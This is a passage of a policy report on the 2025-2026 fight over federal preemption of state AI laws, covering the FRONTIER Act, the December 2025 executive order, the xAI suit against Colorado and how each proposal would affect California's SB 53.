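Republicans who wanted a single national rulebook disagreed about what to put in it. Two days before the White House released its framework, Blackburn published a draft bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Like Sacks, she aimed to replace the patchwork of state laws, and the bill was named to please the president, but AI companies would have disliked much of its content.

*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, describes a draft that differs from the White House's position on copyright and developer liability. The White House holds that training a model on copyrighted work is not infringement but wants the courts to settle the question, while Blackburn's draft would declare that unauthorized training is not fair use. The White House also wants to limit developers' liability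 for what users do. Blackburn would let the US attorney general, state attorneys general and private individuals sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. She would also end Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, and require outside audits for political bias.

A Republican bill along these lines would lose much of the industry support that had driven the push for preemption so far, while a bill closer to the White House framework would risk losing Blackburn again.

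### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. She wrote that the model's hacking ability had persuaded her (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). On June 4, Obernolte, Trahan, and two more members from each party published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act.

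The draft combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the text did not distinguish federalizing these laws from preempting them. The office itself said that the clause would also displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content.

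Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the draft's federal framework the best yet proposed, but thought the preemption clause would make the draft do more harm than good. No existing preemption statute uses the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so courts would have no precedent to follow. He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports displace state rules on the same subjects. He expected most AI safety groups, and others such as child safety advocates, to drop their opposition if the sponsors made that limit clear.

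The sponsors largely did so when they introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on July 23, with a preemption clause limited to transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. States would keep generally applicable laws, rules for businesses and people who use AI, rules for their own purchases, and laws protecting minors, including laws protecting minors that are written specifically for AI. The exception for minors goes further than the March 2026 framework, which protected only generally applicable child safety laws. But the bill drops the three-year limit, so its narrower preemption would be permanent.

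In return, the bill included more federal regulation than the White House had wanted. A new under secretary of commerce would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license outside auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first suspension order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding.

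Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, now supported the bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, remained critical, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) indicates. The House did not vote on the bill. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

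On November 19, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption. Obernolte has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two other new proposals: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

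By December 2026, proposals in Congress had shifted from banning state AI laws without a federal standard to setting a federal standard while restricting state laws little or not at all. The current bills expire with this Congress at the start of January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress controlled by Democrats. Democrats are unlikely to pass the kind of preemption Sacks asked for in 2025, but to pass any bill they will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Republicans could ask for broader preemption in exchange.

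### Who fought over preemption

Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from state officials. *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats, reports that 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it. The governors wrote to the Republican leaders of both chambers. The attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, one from each party, appeared with Cantwell and Blackburn two weeks before the vote. A bipartisan working group of state legislators said after the vote that the moratorium had "further united us" and promised more joint work on AI policy.

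The right was divided over preemption. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who campaigned against preemption on his podcast. In March 2026, more than 50 Republicans wrote to Trump to object to the White House's push against state AI laws. Sacks could not easily dismiss these opponents as Democrats or allies of Anthropic.

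Unions, civil rights groups, religious organizations and child safety advocates also joined the opposition in 2025. AI safety groups were more prominent in 2026. In the week Trahan published the June draft, ARI ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard should "protect at least as much as it preempts".

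Large AI companies and their trade associations asked for preemption in their submissions to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, then lobbied for the moratorium. TechNet, one of these associations, backed the Cruz-Blackburn compromise. Some smaller companies also wanted preemption because of the cost of following different state laws. Alvarez grants that this concern may have some basis, but notes that the industry often opposed federal privacy bills that would have given it a uniform standard.

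The industry's allies also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports candidates who favor a single national framework, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Congress had not passed a preemption law by December 2026.

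The opposing coalition found it easiest to stay united against proposals that offered nothing in return for preemption. Once a bill included serious federal rules, coalition members had to decide how much state power they would give up for them, and Public Knowledge and ARI disagreed.

### What each proposal would do to California's SB 53

Suppose that a large AI developer publishes a safety framework in which it commits to outside testing before every release, and then releases a model without the test. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The proposals would have changed this as follows:

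| Proposal | Could California still enforce SB 53? | Federal rule in its place |
|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | No, for ten years | None |
| Cruz-Blackburn compromise, June 2025 | Not for five years, if the state took the new broadband money | None |
| March 2026 framework | Probably not | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | No, for three years | Similar duties, with outside audits |
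| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably not, on transparency and incident reports | Similar duties, with annual audits and emergency orders |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Yes, where SB 53 is stronger | Federal minimum, with outside verification |

None of the moratorium's exceptions would have covered California's SB 53. The law singles out AI developers, so it is not generally applicable, and its penalties are civil, so the House's exception for criminal law would not have applied. The compromise would at least have let the state keep the law by refusing the money. Under the March 2026 framework, SB 53 would very likely count as regulation of AI development. Under any of these three proposals, if the state lost its power to enforce the law, a developer could break its published commitment without being penalized under an equivalent federal rule.

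Under the July bill, the same developer would face a federal penalty of up to $1 million per violation for each day the violation continued. California's attorney general could opt in to receive companies' reports and bring the case under federal law. The bill would also cover some companies that face lighter requirements under SB 53, which could include a well-funded laboratory with few customers. SB 53's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, while the bill's main threshold is more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

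Whether the July bill would displace SB 53 completely is less certain. The ban covers "new" obligations, and California could argue that duties already in force are not new. The sponsors plainly meant the ban to cover SB 53, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names it among the clause's targets. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because they are not among the three subjects the bill preempts.

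The November revision would leave the most power to the states, though it might help SB 53 only a little. A court would have to compare SB 53 with the federal law duty by duty, and SB 53 requires no audit and has a lower maximum penalty than the July bill. Its 24-hour deadline for reporting an imminent danger might be stricter than the federal rule and so survive. Floor preemption would matter more for future California laws, because the legislature could still go beyond whatever minimum Congress set.

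## The executive order: its tools and their results

### From the leaked draft to the signed order

In November 2025, while Republicans were still trying to put preemption into the defense bill, someone leaked a draft executive order titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* reported, from a summary of the draft, that Sacks was involved in most of the work it assigned to agencies. The draft also attributed California's SB 53 and Colorado's 2024 act to "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", which was close to what Sacks had said about Anthropic a month earlier.

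Bullock (2025) writes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that the order Trump signed on December 11 was almost identical in substance to the draft. But it no longer mentioned SB 53, regulatory capture or catastrophic risk, the last of which the draft had called a "purely speculative suspicion". Bullock thought these omissions made federal action against SB 53 "merely probable" instead of "virtually certain". The final text still criticized Colorado's 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination, which it called "a new Colorado law".

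The executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), tells officials to consult the special adviser for AI and crypto, a post Sacks then held, on which state laws to challenge or list, which grants to restrict, and what the two independent commissions should do. It also tells Sacks and Kratsios to write the legislative recommendation that became the March 2026 framework. The attorney general, the commerce secretary and the commissions kept the power to act.

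The order's reasons for acting before Congress does are ones that Sacks had also given: the burden of 50 sets of rules on startups, ideological bias in models, and states regulating beyond their borders. A letter to the Commerce Department from the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, supported the order and called the state rules "conflicting, burdensome, and imprudent". Governor DeSantis had already objected on December 8 that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", according to the law firm Covington. He was right, but the order that Trump signed three days later does not claim to preempt anything itself. It tells federal officials to use five tools against state laws:

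| Tool | Who must act, and by when | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general, by January 10, 2026 | Created in January; the Justice Department joined a suit against Colorado in April |
| List of "onerous" state laws | Commerce Department, by March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no sign of publication since |
| Condition on BEAD money | Commerce Department, by March 11, 2026 | Deadline missed; no notice by late April |
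| National disclosure standard | Federal Communications Commission (FCC), within 90 days of the list | Not due until Commerce publishes the list |
| Policy statement on deceptive AI | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1; no sign of a final version |

The order also makes exceptions for state laws on child safety, AI computing and data center infrastructure, and the state's own purchase and use of AI, but these apply only to the legislative recommendation. The Justice Department could still sue over a state law that protects children from chatbots, and an agency could still withhold a grant because of it. Bullock reports that some commentators on the right expected agencies to leave such laws alone anyway. He was less sure, because "child safety" is broad enough that states could rewrite many laws the White House dislikes to fit it.

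### The missing list

Several of the tools depend on the Commerce Department's list of state laws, which had to include, at a minimum, laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The first description was aimed at Colorado's AI law. The second could cover SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both require developers to publish safety information. The theory is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel a company to speak.

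Listing a state law would mark it for a possible lawsuit and put the state's federal grants at risk, but it would not make the law invalid. Publishing the list would also start the FCC's 90-day period.

Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (April 24, 2026) reported that Commerce had published neither the list nor the BEAD notice, both more than a month overdue. A White House official promised more progress in the coming weeks and months. Axios noted that the agencies had little time to devise new policies that would survive in court. A full list may also be politically difficult, since Commerce would have to decide whether laws in Republican states, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, are onerous.

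### Lawsuits and the dormant Commerce Clause

The Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 solely to challenge state AI laws, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*. The task force does not have to wait for the list. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but allows any other ground the attorney general finds.

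The first ground is the dormant Commerce Clause argument that Andreessen Horowitz had promoted. Its main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was, and nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states. The producers complained that California was in effect setting rules for farms across the country, much as Sacks complains about AI, but the Supreme Court rejected their challenge. Bullock reads the majority opinion, by Justice Neil Gorsuch, to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it deliberately favors local businesses. SB 53 does not do that, and most of the large developers it regulates are in California.

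Challengers therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), about an Arizona rule requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like the RAISE Act have small benefits because they are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock replies that New York's legislature judged otherwise and that a federal court is unlikely to overrule it. He adds that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws, an area where it had long accepted local regulation.

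The justices in *Ross* disagreed about how to apply the *Pike* test, but most did not want to abandon it. A state AI law with very high costs and trivial benefits could still fail it. SB 53 would be a poor target because it mainly requires the kind of safety plan that, Bullock notes, every frontier developer already writes and publishes.

The second ground is limited because there are few federal AI regulations for a state law to conflict with. Bullock also pointed out that companies could bring such cases themselves. As of December 2025, he knew of no company that had done so against the best-known state laws, and he expected the task force to find "slim pickings".

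### Broadband and other federal grants

Bullock considered the threat to grants the part of the order most likely to affect state legislation. The BEAD notice had to make states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, the money left for purposes other than building broadband networks. He estimated these funds at more than $21 billion, about half of the program and roughly 40 times the sum at stake in the last version of the 2025 moratorium. That version put only new money at risk, but under the order a state could lose money already allocated to it.

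Congress decided how to divide BEAD money among the states without mentioning AI laws. The order tries to link the two on the grounds that a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband projects and the growth of AI applications that use fast networks. Bullock finds this implausible, since a transparency rule for AI developers has little effect on a company laying cable.

States have won a similar case against the Transportation Department, which tried to make its grants conditional on help with immigration enforcement. In November 2025, a federal district court in Rhode Island ruled that the department had exceeded its authority under the grant statutes, acted arbitrarily, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause, which limits the conditions the federal government can attach to grants.

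BEAD funding decisions are harder to challenge in court. The program's statute exempts them from the general law against arbitrary agency action and requires courts hearing suits under the statute to uphold them unless they resulted from corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would probably have to argue that withholding the money was outside the statute altogether, or unconstitutional. Bullock thought they had a decent chance but that "no one knows for sure".

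Beyond broadband, the order tells every agency to review its discretionary grants and consider asking states for a binding promise not to enforce their AI laws while they receive the money. Such grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that the federal government gives to state and local governments. The review has no deadline. Most of the grants have nothing to do with AI, so the legal position would vary by program.

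Even a state that expected to win in court might not want to wait years for the money. But the threat is weakest against California and New York, the two states with the frontier laws that Sacks has criticized most. Bullock quotes two conservative policy analysts, Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed during the moratorium fight that small conservative states need broadband funds while California and New York "can afford to take a pass".

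### What the two commissions can do

The order asks the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets. The FCC would need authority from Congress to do this, and the Communications Act gives it power over telecommunications. The commission's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the FCC was "taking a look" at whether the act also covers AI.

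Even supporters of preemption doubt that the FCC has this authority. Bullock cites Lawrence Spiwak, a strong supporter who studied the question and called the attempt "a Quixotic exercise in futility". The Supreme Court has also made such attempts harder in recent years. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance. In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, an earlier commentary on the leaked draft, Bullock (2025) suggested that the FCC and Sacks might only propose a standard for Congress to enact. That would avoid the problem of authority but leave preemption to Congress again.

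On July 1, 2026, almost four months after the order's deadline, the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The FTC (2026) argues that consumers expect an AI system to be accurate and objective, so a company that secretly distorts the system's answers for ideological reasons violates the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It concludes that a state law forcing a company to do this is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with the federal ban, and gives Colorado's act as its example.

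*Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes in its subheading that Colorado had repealed the provisions at issue seven weeks earlier. Even without the repeal, the example was weak. Bullock notes that the 2024 act covered only "unlawful" discrimination and did not require any false output. A lender that changed how it scored loan applicants would make different decisions without lying to anyone.

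The proposal also weakens the case for preemption by letting companies rely on disclosure. The law firm Reed Smith, in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026), explains that a company can avoid deceiving users by telling them clearly and repeatedly that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they asked for. A company could therefore make that disclosure and also obey the state law. The FTC could still argue that the state law is an obstacle to federal policy, but it could not easily claim that obeying both is impossible.

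The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the comments would help it write a final policy to advance American AI dominance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) wrote in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". A final policy would not invalidate a state law, but companies and the Justice Department could cite it in court as the FTC's opinion. Bullock knew of no case in which the FTC had used this ban to preempt a state civil rights or consumer law.

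### The Colorado case

Colorado's leading Democrats had wanted to change the 2024 act long before the federal government got involved. Governor Polis expressed reservations when he signed it. In 2025, Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, and other senior Democrats persuaded the legislature to delay it, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). By March 2026, a working group that Polis had set up had proposed a substantial rewrite.

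On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, sued Weiser in federal court to block the act. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* records six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24. It was the first time the department had intervened in a case against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

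The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, rather than relying on either ground named in the order. It objected to the duty to prevent unintentional unequal impact by race or sex, arguing that a company could comply only by treating people differently because of those characteristics. It also objected that the act exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

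The first objection, if accepted, would affect laws well beyond AI, because federal employment law has since the 1970s also restricted some practices that unintentionally affect groups unequally. The second is narrower, because a state could meet it by deleting the exemption. Neither would help in a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not deal with discrimination.

No court has ruled on these arguments. xAI and Weiser first asked for a pause on their own, then jointly with the federal government, and a magistrate judge granted the joint request on April 27. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) requires xAI to ask for a preliminary injunction, a temporary block on the law while the case continues, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. Weiser may not investigate or penalize any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court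 decides on that request. The pause covers the 2024 act and any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session. The judge cited savings in time and cost and did not consider whether the act was constitutional.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14. It drops the broad duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and focuses on transparency, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. Under the law, as described in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), developers must give documentation to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses must notify people that they use the technology and make further disclosures after an unfavorable decision. People can also correct wrong data about themselves.

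The federal intervention may have hurried the legislature, though the case that it caused the decision to rewrite the act is weaker. StateScoop reported around the time of the joint motion that nobody had yet introduced a bill based on the working group's proposal, with the session due to end in mid-May. But the old act was going to take effect on June 30, and legislators had already postponed it once because they expected to revise it, so they had good reason to act in May even without a lawsuit.

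The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Weiser's office has to adopt rules for it before then. The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that companies had only a nonbinding statement that Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". It asked that companies get at least 12 months to comply after the rules are final.

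For now, the court's pause gives companies stronger protection than that statement does. The pause will last into 2027 if xAI files its request after the rules are final, unless the parties settle or the court changes its order. xAI and the Justice Department will probably have to revise their arguments, because Colorado has repealed the duty they mainly attacked.

### Whether other states held back

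States kept passing AI laws after the order. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) described them as increasingly doing what Trump had warned them not to do. *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026) reports that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 1,539 AI bills introduced and 280 enacted in 2026. These figures do not show how many laws states would have passed without the order. New York University's narrower count found slightly fewer laws enacted in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but a small fall could have many causes.

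Some of the new laws are substantial. Since October 1, Connecticut has required employers to say in mass layoff notices whether AI played a part, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Colorado, the only state the order criticized by name, passed a chatbot law in the same session that it narrowed its 2024 act. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains that chatbot operators will have to estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to an AI, and have procedures for responding to users who mention suicide.

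The White House may have had more effect through direct pressure on Republicans. Axios reported in April that it was calling state legislators and intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked, which Axios called an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach". A Republican legislator has more to lose from a quarrel with Trump than a Democrat in California does, regardless of how a court would rule on the bill. It is hard to measure how often this worked, because a sponsor who weakens or drops a bill after a private call may give another reason in public.

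The states with the main frontier laws show little sign of a similar effect. California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order and remains in force. New York weakened the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul's stated objection was that its obligations were too vague. The amended act still requires more of developers than SB 53 does.
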